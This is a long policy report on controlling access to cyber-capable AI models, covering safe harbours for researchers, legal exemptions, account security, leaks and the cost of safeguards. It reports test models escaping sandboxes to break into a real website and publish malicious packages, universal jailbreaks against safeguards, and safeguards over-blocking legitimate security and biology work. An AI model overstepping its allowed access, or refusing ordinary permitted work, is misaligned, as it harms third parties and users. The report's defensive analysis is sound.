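Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, told models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real website. A model treated the site as part of the exercise, broke in through a basic flaw, and used credentials it had found to operate the site.

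Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the incidents at Anthropic dated back to April. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic announced the halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). ITPro traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations at one contractor, Irregular.

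Vetting the testers would not have prevented any of this, because AISI is a government institute, Irregular is a professional testing firm, and both were doing what they had declared. The failure was in the test environment. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, when it allows internet access or lowered safeguards, and how testers monitor and stop a run.

### Safe harbours for independent researchers

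A researcher without a contract may look just like an attacker. Someone who sends 500 variations of a forbidden prompt could be measuring how often a safeguard fails or trying to get past it, and the developer's monitoring, if it works, will flag them in either case.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to make two commitments to people who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbours to policymakers and developers, which suggests that such protection had not become standard. Their version covers only auditors who follow established good practice, and it has to avoid a liability gap, in which somebody suffers harm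 and nobody is responsible.

The cyber programmes do not meet this need. Anthropic bars any request with stated malicious intent in every tier, but a researcher testing whether a classifier catches such requests has to write some, so even an approved researcher could be breaking the rules. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

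A safe harbour is less risky for a developer than exempting an evaluator from safeguards, because the safeguards stay on and the researcher gets only what a member of the public could get by trying. However, an attacker could claim to be a researcher to keep an account open. A developer could require researchers to register the account, the dates and the kind of test before they start, and to report what they find by a deadline. An attacker could easily register, but after finding a working jailbreak would have to either report it, which lets the developer fix it, or lose the protection. Researchers can also use harmless stand-ins for the most dangerous requests, so that a successful test doesn't leave them with instructions for a pathogen.

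### What the law exempts

The exemptions in the laws below determine when each law's duties apply. None of them requires a developer to give anyone a model without safeguards or to leave an account open. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has several exemptions that relate to testing and private use.

| Provision | What it excludes | What remains covered |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development | Systems and models that also serve another purpose |
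| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service | Testing in real-world conditions, and duties under other EU law |
| Article 2(10) | The duties of individuals who use a system for purely personal, non-professional activity | Professional users, and the system's provider |
| Article 2(12) | Systems released under free and open-source licences | High-risk systems, prohibited practices, and systems with transparency duties |
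| Article 53(2) | Two documentation duties for open-source general-purpose models | Copyright and training-data duties, and every model with systemic risk |

The personal exemption covers a hobbyist who tests a home router but not Northgate's staff, even when they test only Northgate's own network. Article 53(2) applies only to developers who publish a model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model. It excludes the most capable models, because the Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of those models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, whether or not the weights are public.

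Article 2(8) fits the incidents of 2026 badly. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which describes a planned trial. The definition doesn't clearly include or exclude a test that was meant to run in a simulation but reached a real website by mistake.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, exempts some evaluation from two reporting requirements. The law requires a report when a developer deploys a model, but giving the model to an outsider primarily for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. Developers must also report critical safety incidents. These are incidents that involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, or in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Such deception does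 not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting. The high threshold for harm explains this better than the evaluation exemption, which covers only deception that a test was designed to provoke. California's attorney general still sued OpenAI in November and called the incident one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

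The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also excluded evaluation from its definition of deployment, and it did not count accredited universities as large developers when they were doing academic research. Before the governor signed the act in December, she and the legislature's leaders agreed to bring the text closer to California's. The June exemptions are therefore better evidence of what lawmakers wanted than of what the final law requires.

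### Two meanings of local use

People who ask for a local-use exemption may mean that the model runs on their own machine or that it acts only on their own systems, and a model can do one without the other.

| | Acts on the user's own systems | Acts on someone else's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs on the user's machine | A hospital uses downloaded weights to scan its booking server | A criminal uses the same weights to scan the hospital |
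| Model runs on the developer's servers | Northgate uses Claude to test its own network | A thief uses Northgate's login to attack a bank |

Where the model runs affects privacy and determines whether the developer has any control, since no request reaches the developer once the weights are on someone else's computer. The model's location does not indicate what the target is. Coding tools make the two easy to confuse because they often run commands on the user's laptop while the model runs in the developer's data centre.

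A prompt does not show whose machine is the target either. A request to find a way into the machine at 10.0.0.5 could come from someone testing their own equipment or from an intruder already inside a hospital's network, because any private network can use addresses that begin with 10. Even "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself, proves little, because a user can forward a connection so that a distant server appears under that name.

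A user who truthfully claims to be testing their own software can still end up with something harmful, because an exploit that works on their copy of a common program works on everyone else's too. An exemption for local use is therefore safer for actions, such as scanning a server for missing patches, than for outputs the user can reuse elsewhere, such as exploit code.

Proof of ownership would settle part of the question. A website's owner can put a code chosen by the AI developer on the site, and the administrator of a cloud account can run a command in it. Anthropic already uses the second method to link customers' accounts to its verification programme, and could apply the same check to the target of a test. Such a check would have stopped the break-in at Irregular, because nobody there could have put a code on a stranger's website. But an intruder who has taken control of a system may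 also be able to pass the check, and it doesn't work for software without an address, such as a program file on a disk.

An isolated environment deals with accidents better than ownership checks do. The developer, or a company it trusts, runs a copy of the customer's system on machines with no route to the outside. As Irregular learned, a statement that no such route exists is not enough, so the tester should try to connect to an outside address before the run and repeatedly during it, and stop the run if an attempt succeeds. If the customer receives only a finding, such as "the patch works", they don't get an exploit they could misuse. However, the copy may differ from the real system, and some flaws appear only in the original.

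For tests that need some connection, a compromise is to limit outbound traffic: the customer lists the addresses the agent may contact and blocks the rest. Anthropic requires organisations in its two upper tiers to attest that they have such controls and that their testers use devices the organisation controls. It does not ask this of Defense Access customers. An attestation is only the customer's word, but a false one gives Anthropic grounds to withdraw the grant. The customer also needs to choose the permitted addresses carefully, because an agent can use a permitted site to get out of the test network. AISI's agents needed the internet for tools, and GitHub, a common source of tools, was one of the services that Sol misused. Storing a private copy of the tools inside the test network would have removed the need for a connection.

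### Which exemptions need more than a declaration

A stated purpose is enough to justify an exemption when lying about it would gain the user little, but not when a lie would give them a capability the public doesn't have or when an honest mistake could affect strangers.

| Exemption | What it can rest on |
|---|---|
| Protection from account bans for research on a public model | A purpose registered in advance, then a report of the findings |
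| Scanning and patching one's own systems | A declaration, where the public model already allows the work |
| Developing or testing exploits on one's own systems | Vetting, proof of control over the target, and tested limits on outgoing connections |
| Evaluating a model without its safeguards | A named evaluator and an environment that someone has tested and monitors throughout |
| Examining unreleased models or training records | Vetted staff on the developer's premises, free to publish what they could not see |

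Emergencies such as the attack on Hugging Face are the hardest cases to fit into tiered access, because even a two-day review takes too long. A developer could accept a company's declaration as grounds for a few hours of log and malware analysis, and vet the company while it works. That analysis would help an impostor much less than a working exploit would. The company would still have to prove that live servers were its own before testing an exploit on them.

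## Keeping access with approved users and noticing when it leaks

A developer checks that users are eligible when it approves them, but their access may last for months. Suppose someone uses the account of a tester at Northgate, the hypothetical London security firm, to request 300 exploits at three in the morning. Someone may have stolen her login. She may have applied under a false name, lent the account to a friend, or decided to attack somebody herself. She may also be finishing a job for a client in Singapore. The requests could look identical, yet replacing her login would help only if it had been stolen. A scheme can also fail when nobody misuses approved access, if the public model's safeguards break and ordinary users get capabilities the developer meant to reserve.

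### Protecting the login

An account with reduced refusals is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, and a fake login page can collect its password. OpenAI therefore told individual members of its cyber programme to protect their accounts with a hardware-backed *passkey* from 1 September 2026, Biometric Update reported. A passkey keeps a secret on the user's device, which proves that it holds the secret by answering a fresh challenge from the website. The user types nothing that a fake page could collect, and the passkey works only on the genuine site.

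OpenAI requires each member's account to have two secure sign-in methods, at least one of which must be a physical key that cannot copy its secret to another device. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager can serve only as the second method. If either method alone opens the account, the account is only as safe as the weaker one. Existing members now have until 1 October to comply, a month longer than OpenAI first announced. Those who don't comply keep ChatGPT but return to the public level of access.

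Account recovery could defeat these protections, because a thief who persuades a support agent to reset a login doesn't need the key. OpenAI's support staff therefore cannot reset these accounts. A user who has lost every sign-in method needs a recovery key saved earlier and then has to wait 48 hours, presumably so that the real owner can notice if someone else has started the process. That delay could seriously harm a defender who is responding to an attack, and a user who has also lost the recovery keys may never get the account back.

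OpenAI's passkey rule applies to individuals, who with few exceptions can get only Daybreak Blue. Organisations go through separate onboarding, and OpenAI's help pages list no equivalent login rule for them. Anthropic publishes security requirements for organisations in each of its tiers, and those for the lowest tier become stricter on 15 December 2026.

| Requirement | Defense Access until 14 December | Defense Access from 15 December | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
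|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Any kind | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant |
| API keys in Claude Console | Must expire within seven days | Not allowed | Turned off | Turned off |
| Company-domain accounts, controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices | No | No | No | Yes |

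*Multi-factor authentication* requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. A fake login page can collect that code too, so Anthropic is moving to phishing-resistant methods such as passkeys.

Anthropic can enforce the rule on API keys itself, because a workspace in Claude Console stays inactive until its settings comply. But Anthropic relies on the organisation's assurance that the requirements for devices and background checks are met.

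### Why Anthropic is phasing out static keys

Software that runs unattended can't use a hardware key that a person has to touch. A program that scans code overnight usually sends an *API key*, a long secret string, with each request instead. Anyone who copies a static key can use it from another computer until someone cancels it, and their requests look to the developer like an approved customer's. Keys also leak easily because people leave them in code, settings files and logs.

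Replacing keys every seven days limits the damage from theft. If thefts happen at random points in the cycle, a stolen key works for another three and a half days on average. For a credential that lasts an hour, the average would be 30 minutes.

Anthropic's replacement, described in Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, works in four steps:

1. The program gets a signed statement of its identity from a service the customer already uses, such as AWS, Google Cloud or Okta.
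2. The program sends this statement to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic checks it against rules that the customer has set in Claude Console.
4. Anthropic returns a short-lived token for a *service account*, an account that belongs to software instead of a person.

According to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, the customer then has no static Anthropic credential to create, replace or leak. Static keys remain available outside the cyber programme, and Anthropic's *Authentication* recommends them for prototypes, scripts and local development.

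Short-lived tokens make the customer's identity service more important. An intruder who controls the program's server can keep requesting new tokens, and an overly broad rule could give tokens to programs outside the security team. The token also names a service account, so the customer needs its own records to identify which tester started a job.

Aembit, which sells identity software, warns that if an old key remains in a program's settings during the switch, the program silently uses that key instead of the new system. A company may then believe it has stopped using static keys when it hasn't. Anthropic's ban should expose the mistake, because a workspace that doesn't allow keys would refuse the request.

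### Approved networks and controlled devices

OpenAI still accepts API keys for GPT‑6 Cyber, its strongest cyber model, but only when the request comes from a network address on an approved list. Someone who copies Northgate's key and tries it from home gets an error. For this model, the list partly makes up for a gap in Daybreak's request settings, which don't restrict a thief who has a project's key.

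A network address identifies a building or a server, though, and doesn't distinguish between the people using it. An intruder already inside Northgate's network would pass the check. The list can also block honest users, for instance after the company moves its software to a new server.

A passkey protects the sign-in, but malware on the tester's laptop can act through a session she has already opened. If Northgate manages the laptop, it can address this weakness by installing updates and removing unapproved software, and it can also cut off a lost machine. Anthropic requires managed devices only in its upper two tiers. A volunteer who maintains open-source software has no IT department to manage a laptop, so extending the rule to Defense Access would exclude some of the people that tier is for.

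### Accounts under false identities

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed the largest public case of false accounts on its service. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so they could train their own models on its answers. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

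| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says gave the accounts away |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

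The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also reach, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic noticed the campaigns by looking across accounts and seeing huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few abilities. Other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms confirmed some of its findings. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

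Closing accounts one at a time did not work well because the proxy services replaced them. Anthropic built classifiers to recognise this kind of copying and tools to find coordinated accounts. It also shared technical details with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, and began working to make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival. It tightened its checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which it called the most commonly exploited routes for setting up false accounts. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these accounts had reduced refusals, but its list shows that people already apply to security programmes under false pretences.

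Anthropic can count suspicious accounts in its own records, so its figures for the scale of the campaigns are probably sound. Linking those accounts to the three companies takes more inference, and Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. It also competes with all three and used the disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported the campaigns as Anthropic's claim. Anthropic's account has some support from OpenAI, which told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also got round its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

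An ID check would make a network of this size far harder to build, since each account would need a different person's document and face. The check would help less against someone who wants to break into a bank, because one false identity may be enough. That person also would not generate the mass traffic that exposed the copying campaigns. For a cyber tier, the developer has to look for smaller links, such as an applicant who shares a device or payment card with someone it has already removed.

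### Access that its holder shares

The best-known leak of a restricted cyber model began with a person who had legitimate access. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview. They had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used this person's credentials.

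The group had been using the model for at least a week when the story came out. The Next Web reported that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. No public evidence shows that Anthropic had noticed the access before the story. The day after it came out, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating possible access through a contractor's systems. It told CBS News that it had found no sign of a breach beyond those systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). No final account of the investigation appears to be public.

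The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks, so even a good monitor for attacks would have had nothing to flag. Signs of who was using the model, such as unfamiliar devices or several people on one login, would have been more useful than the text of the group's requests.

The leak also came through a company that helps Anthropic develop its models. Anthropic's later seat limits and application checks apply to customers in its verification programme, so a developer needs equally strict rules for its suppliers. These rules could restrict access to named users and controlled devices, and set an end date for each contractor's access.

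About 40 companies had official access to Mythos at the time. David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, estimated that this meant thousands of people. "It was bound to happen", he told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. A simple model supports him. If each of n people has a chance p of letting access leak in a year, and their behaviour is independent, the chance of at least one leak is

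1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that p, the chance that any one person leaks access, is one in a thousand. The chance of at least one leak is then 2.5% for 25 people, about 7% for 75 people and about 86% for 2,000. Anthropic's limit of 75 seats for Red Team Access therefore keeps the risk low within one company, but it doesn't cap the total number of people with access. If 40 companies had 75 testers each, 3,000 people would have access and the chance of a leak would be about 95%. A developer running a large programme should expect leaks and plan how to find them.

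Lindner went further and inferred that China must already have breached the model. The incident doesn't establish this, because the group had an insider's help.

Bans on resale and sharing are hard to enforce. Hardware keys help a little, because only someone with the physical key can sign in. They don't stop a holder from signing in for a friend or passing on what the model writes.

### Approved users who misuse their grant

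A dishonest tester at Northgate would pass every login control, because she would sign in with her own key, on her managed laptop, from an approved address. Background checks might have stopped Northgate from hiring her, but they cover only her past.

Northgate is in a better position than Anthropic to catch her. It needs a client's permission to test the client's systems, so it can keep a list of approved tests. If she asks for an exploit for a program that none of Northgate's current clients runs, the firm can spot the mismatch by comparing her requests with that list, which Anthropic doesn't have. Northgate could also require a second person to approve exploit development, so she would have to find an accomplice or lie convincingly to a colleague.

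Such comparisons depend on tracing the requests to her, so shared logins and service accounts weaken them. They fail altogether if the firm's owners are part of the scheme. Anthropic's own monitoring matters most in that case, which is one reason it normally requires programme members to let it retain data.

### When the public model's safeguards fail

Users without approval can sometimes get restricted help by jailbreaking the public model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection against this besides trained refusals. For GPT‑5.6 Sol and its smaller version Terra, a classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If this suggests a harmful answer, the system pauses the text while a separate check determines whether to block it. Other systems scan for dangerous patterns across several conversations.

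OpenAI is most concerned about *universal jailbreaks*, which work for many different requests. A serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would make slow progress. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. When someone reports one, the company reproduces it, fixes the weakness and tests again.

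Callahan reports in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* that AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in Sol's cyber safeguards.

With this kind of jailbreak, the developer has no grant of access to withdraw, so it has to tighten the safeguards for everyone, which makes the model less useful to honest users. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It acknowledges that they also interfere with harmless work, and it lets users in ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The developer should also search its records for earlier uses of the jailbreak, because the fix affects only new requests.

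### How quickly a developer can withdraw access

A thief can use a stolen account until the developer notices and cuts off access. Noticing usually takes much longer than cutting it off. AISI took three days to notice its July evaluation incident and about an hour to contain it. The group with access to Mythos had it for at least a week. OpenAI says that when an owner changes an API project's Daybreak settings, the change can take about 15 minutes to take effect, which is slow for an emergency but short compared with the days a leak can go unnoticed.

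The developer should first withdraw access from the smallest unit that would stop the suspected misuse, such as one session, key or user. Suspending all of Northgate's access because one laptop was stolen would stop its other testers from helping clients. If the developer can't tell which account leaked, it may have to suspend the whole workspace. Separate workspaces and named users help the developer suspend only the access that was compromised.

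Cutting off access doesn't recover what the model has already written. The developer and the customer need to find out which exploits the account obtained and warn whoever runs the affected software. They need stored conversations to do this, but Anthropic normally deletes unflagged ones after 30 days, so if someone discovers a leak after six weeks, the records of the first 12 days are gone. A customer with zero data retention may have to rely on its own logs.

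An operator could begin by watching for the following signs that access may have leaked. Most have an innocent explanation, so the first response should limit possible harm without treating the user as guilty.

| Warning sign | Possible causes | First response | If the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A login from an unfamiliar device or country | Theft, sharing or travel | End open sessions and ask for the hardware key again | Replace all credentials and review what the account obtained |
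| A request from an unapproved address or with a retired key | A copied key or an outdated program | Refuse the request and call the customer's security contact | Cancel the key and search for earlier use |
| New applicants who share a payment card or device | False identities or one employer paying for several staff | Hold the applications and check each person | Reject the linked applications together and alert other developers |
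| Near-identical prompts across many accounts | Coordinated copying or a popular software tool | Compare payment, timing and network records | Close the linked accounts together |
| One named seat active day and night | Sharing, resale or an unattended agent | Ask which people and programs use it | Remove the seat and check the holder's other access |
| An exploit request for a system with no approved test | Insider misuse or a new client | Pause exploit development and ask for the owner's permission | Withdraw the user's access and warn the system's owner |
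| A hardware key removed or another security setting weakened | A mistake or an intruder | Suspend the tier until the setting is fixed | Repeat the identity check before restoring access |
| An outsider reports unauthorised use | A leak that monitoring missed, or a false claim | Preserve the logs and ask for proof | Close the affected route and check every account that used it |
| Ordinary users get help reserved for a tier | A failed safeguard or a mistaken setting | Reproduce the problem and restrict the feature | Fix it for everyone, retest and search past requests |

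## Measuring whether the restrictions are worth their cost

Logins, seat limits and monitoring help a developer limit a capability to approved users. They don't show whether the restriction is worthwhile, because even one that keeps out every unapproved user may block more useful work than harmful work.

A judge needs to know how much harm the restriction prevents, how much defensive work the approved users do with their access, how much legitimate work the developer blocks, how long applicants wait, and how soon attackers can get an unrestricted substitute. A simple model connects these. Suppose a restriction prevents harm worth h a month, costs defenders b a month in blocked or delayed work, and loses its effect after L months, when a substitute appears. Let r be the later harm that people avoid because the restriction gave defenders time to fix flaws first. The restriction is then worth

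L(h − b) + r

Once a substitute appears, h falls towards zero while b continues, so a restriction that made sense in April may have mostly downsides by December. Patching also matters, because if defenders fix nothing extra during the L months, r is zero and the restriction has only postponed the harm.

Developers and government testers have published some relevant figures. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports the first results of the programme that gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, estimates how long it takes before open-weight models can substitute for frontier ones.

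| Quantity | A published figure | Who published it | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | One fraudulent $1.5 million transfer stopped at a bank | Anthropic | How many attacks the restriction itself prevented |
| Defensive work enabled | Flaws found, reported and patched | Anthropic, OpenAI and Mozilla | How many of them a public model would also have found |
| Legitimate work blocked | About 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, as reported by Help Net Security | How many blocked requests were legitimate |
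| Delay | Review targets of two days and two weeks | Anthropic | How long applicants actually wait |
| Time until a substitute exists | 4 to 7 months | AISI | Whether open models will match the jump that closed models made in April |

Mythos Preview helped a bank notice that an attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The case shows a benefit of giving defenders access, but it isn't evidence about the attacks that would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone.

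Review times are also only part of the delay. A two-day review adds little to a repair that takes two weeks, which is Anthropic's average for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. But a security team outside Glasswing had to wait from April until at least August for Anthropic to widen access to Mythos models. That four-month wait matches the low end of AISI's estimate, so the team could have spent much of its head start waiting.

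### What defenders have found and fixed

The best-documented results come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.

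Of the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos found, Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* guessed that many of the flaws were minor, because Mozilla's public advisory credited only three CVE numbers to Claude. CVE credits are a poor guide to severity here, because Mozilla did not give most of the fixes their own CVE number.

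According to Anthropic, an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Mythos Preview found about 12 times as many flaws, but the two scans may have differed in time, budget and tools, so the change of model may not account for the whole increase.

Project Glasswing's totals are larger and harder to check. Anthropic says its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Anthropic hasn't published most of the partners' findings, because doing so before users install the patches would help attackers.

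Anthropic gives more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, the numbers at each stage were as follows.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---:|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
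| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include 175 that maintainers had asked to receive before anyone checked them, so the reported flaws are not a subset of the confirmed ones. Of the flaws that people examined, about 90% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. If that 62% holds for the rest, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to its dashboard as quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. Anthropic had already answered part of this criticism, saying that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, that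 most of that period had not yet passed, and that some maintainers patch without announcing it. It also conceded that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

After five months, outsiders still could not match Anthropic's claims about Glasswing to the evidence, according to the security company VulnCheck. It examined Anthropic's public ledger of Glasswing findings and found many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, and the dates in it did not show when each finding was added. VulnCheck did consider AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

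OpenAI's researchers used GPT‑6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), they sent Mozilla evidence, repeatable tests and proposed patches, and showed that 30 known issues were more serious than people had thought. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the owners had patched everything, but Help Net Security reports that many, but not all, of the Firefox flaws had been fixed.

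GPT‑6 Cyber found 81 flaws, and Mythos Preview found 180 of the same severity. This doesn't make GPT‑6 Cyber the weaker model, because it searched a browser that Mozilla had already spent months repairing. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said each round of work with Claude had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find".

### Comparing with the next best tool

A useful way to judge restrictions is to compare the restricted model with what defenders could have used instead. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. Because the flaws were already public, some may have been in either model's training data. The results were similar in OpenAI's new test of attacks on websites, where GPT‑6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws and the general model GPT‑6 Astra found 32%.

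These gains are real but much smaller than the headline totals suggest. Defenders also patched many flaws with a public model, Opus 4.7. Claude Security customers used it to patch over 2,100 in three weeks, more than 20 times the number of patches Anthropic could count from its open-source scan. The customers were fixing their own code, while the open-source repairs depended largely on volunteers. For many organisations, being able to fix the flaws they find may matter more than having access to the strongest model.

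### Why a flaw found is not an attack prevented

A patched flaw prevents an attack only if someone would otherwise have exploited it, the people at risk install the patch, and the attacker doesn't simply use another flaw. Let N be the number of patched flaws and a the chance that an attacker would have used a given flaw. Let i be the share of affected systems that install the patch, and s the share of attacks that the attacker can't carry out some other way. The expected number of attacks prevented is roughly

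N × a × i × s

Suppose defenders patch 100 flaws that each had a 2% chance of leading to an attack. If 80% of systems install the patches and half of the attacks have no alternative route, the patches prevent 0.8 attacks on average. If defenders instead patch 1,000 obscure flaws that each had a 0.1% chance, they patch ten times as many flaws but prevent only 0.4 attacks under the same assumptions.

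Counts of exploits also mix new flaws with known ones. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT‑6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but only 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. Exploits for the other 360 may have shown maintainers how urgent the repairs were, but they did not reveal new dangers. A working exploit is still stronger evidence that code is unsafe than a model's opinion.

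Mozilla observed that an elite human researcher could have found all 271 Firefox flaws, so well-funded attackers could have found them too. That makes fixing the flaws more valuable. It also means that keeping Mythos from those attackers prevents less harm, because some of them never needed it.

A better test would track attacks after the software is patched. Glasswing began with about 50 partners and later added around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. A researcher could compare attacks on software that partners scanned early with those on similar software that they scanned later. The comparison would be imperfect, because Anthropic chose the most important software first and attackers probably prefer it too.

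### Legitimate work that the safeguards block

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards were deliberately conservative, would sometimes catch harmless requests, and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate could be much higher for security workers. If 4% of all sessions involved security or biology, the safeguards could trigger in every one of those sessions and the average could still be below 5%.

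The safeguards made some obvious mistakes early on. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" sent the author to a weaker model, though Fable soon answered it normally. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. These cases don't show how often such errors happened.

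The blocks also made the public model hard to judge. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, it fell back to Opus 4.8 every time. Scores from such tests may partly or wholly reflect Opus 4.8's performance instead of Fable 5's.

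Anthropic loosened the safeguards twice during the autumn. With Fable 5.1, medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. In early testing across its chat and coding products, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%.

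The 55% figure is the fall in all blocks, though it is sometimes read as the fall in blocks on legitimate requests. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 1,000 requests, 800 of them legitimate and 200 dangerous. A 55% fall leaves 450 blocks, but the mix of legitimate and dangerous requests among them could vary widely.

| What the new safeguards let through | Legitimate requests still blocked | Dangerous requests still blocked |
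|---|---:|---:|
| 550 legitimate requests | 250 | 200 |
| 450 legitimate and 100 dangerous requests | 350 | 100 |
| 350 legitimate and 200 dangerous requests | 450 | 0 |

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1, which would put the actual result near the first row. To confirm this, outsiders would need to know the share of blocked requests that were legitimate for both versions. Errors remain, since Le Goff notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that an independent tester saw Fable 5.2 hand over a request for a plan to strengthen an application's security.

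OpenAI also acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, but the completion rates it has published by tier cover only advanced attack requests.

### How soon an open model can do the same

AISI compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. The second used *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for the closed model with the most similar results and measured the time between their releases.

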